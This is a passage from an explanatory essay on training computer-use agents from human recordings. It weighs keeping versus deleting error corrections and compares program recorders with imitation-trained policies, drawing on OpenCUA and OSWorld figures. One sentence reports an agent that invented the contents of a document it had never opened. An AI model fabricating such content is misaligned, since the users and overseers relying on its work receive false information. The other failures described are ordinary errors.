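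These figures depend on the assumption that keeping corrections teaches recovery without teaching the errors. A policy that imitates every step of the clerk's recording might learn to type a wrong amount and then undo it. Deleting only the wrong amount would be worse, because the policy would learn to press undo when there was nothing to correct.

Wang and colleagues found some support for training on reflection. They trained a model on the same roughly 17,000 recordings with either shorter written reasoning or longer, reflective reasoning. The model completed 11.5% of the 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark with the shorter reasoning and 15.3% with the longer, a gain of about 14 tasks. They think the improvement came from better self-correction, but the longer reasoning also covered planning and memory, which could have helped by themselves. They also warn that results vary considerably between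 runs.

The experiment also didn't compare keeping corrections with deleting them. To compare them, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same recordings, deleting the corrections for one copy and excluding only the errors from the loss for the other. They could then start both copies in situations where something had already gone wrong and count how often each finished the task. Both copies would need the same amount of training, because deleting corrections also leaves less to learn from.

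The finished OpenCUA models still recovered poorly from errors. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps lifted the largest model's success rate only from 44.9% to 45.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to most tasks needing fewer than 50 steps, and partly to models that fail to detect their errors or loop through the same actions. Some of a smaller model's failed runs differed from its successful ones only by a stray click or a failure to press "Save".

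Human corrections may not cover the errors that agents make. People mistype numbers and forget attachments, while the agent in the email example invented the contents of a document it had never opened. In another case from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a model needed a wage figure from the most recent tax return. The 2023 and 2024 returns were both on screen, and at its 24th action it opened the 2023 one. A person could easily do the same, but might notice the year on the next page. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* pairs its benchmark with a method for synthesising training data on recovery, which could supply cases that human recordings lack.

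Corrections that come long after the error are also harder to learn from. By default, the OpenCUA models see only three screenshots, with short written descriptions of the earlier actions. When the clerk reopens her invoice in step 8, the screen on which she typed 510 is no longer among the three, so the model would have to connect her correction to the error through the written history.

### Different versions for programs and policies

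A program that repeats the clerk's task should go straight to the right result. It copies the amount from the invoice and won't mistype it, so it doesn't need an example of an undo. A policy chooses each action as it goes and can choose wrongly, so it needs examples of recovering from mistakes. The correction in these nine steps should therefore be removed for the program but kept for the policy.

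| Step | Program recorder | Policy trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Types 150 | Delete | Keep in the history, but do not imitate |
| Presses undo | Delete | Imitate |
| Types 510 | Replace with the amount on the invoice | Keep in the history, but do not imitate |
| Reads the tax code and goes back | Keep as a lookup | Imitate |
| Types the tax code | Keep, using the code from the lookup | Imitate |
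| Sends the invoice | Keep | Keep in the history, but do not imitate |
| Changes 510 to 501 | Delete, if she confirms that 510 was an error | Imitate |
| Sends the invoice again | Delete, if she confirms that 510 was an error | Imitate |

The first send is the least obvious case. Sending is the right action when the form is correct, but here the amount was wrong. A policy that imitates this step learns to send an invoice without checking it. An example of someone noticing the 510 before sending would be better training data, but this recording doesn't contain one.

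A program may still need some recovery steps for problems it doesn't cause, such as a failed upload or a page that won't load. If the clerk's recording shows her attaching a scan again after an upload fails, the recorder should make the program repeat that step only when the upload fails. Without the second attempt, the program would get stuck after a failed upload, and if it always repeated the step, it would attach two copies whenever the first upload worked.

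Since the two versions differ, it makes sense to keep the original recording and store the deletions separately, with the reason for each. If the program later enters T7 for a supplier with a different code, someone can find the rule that removed the visit to the supplier's page and put the visit back.
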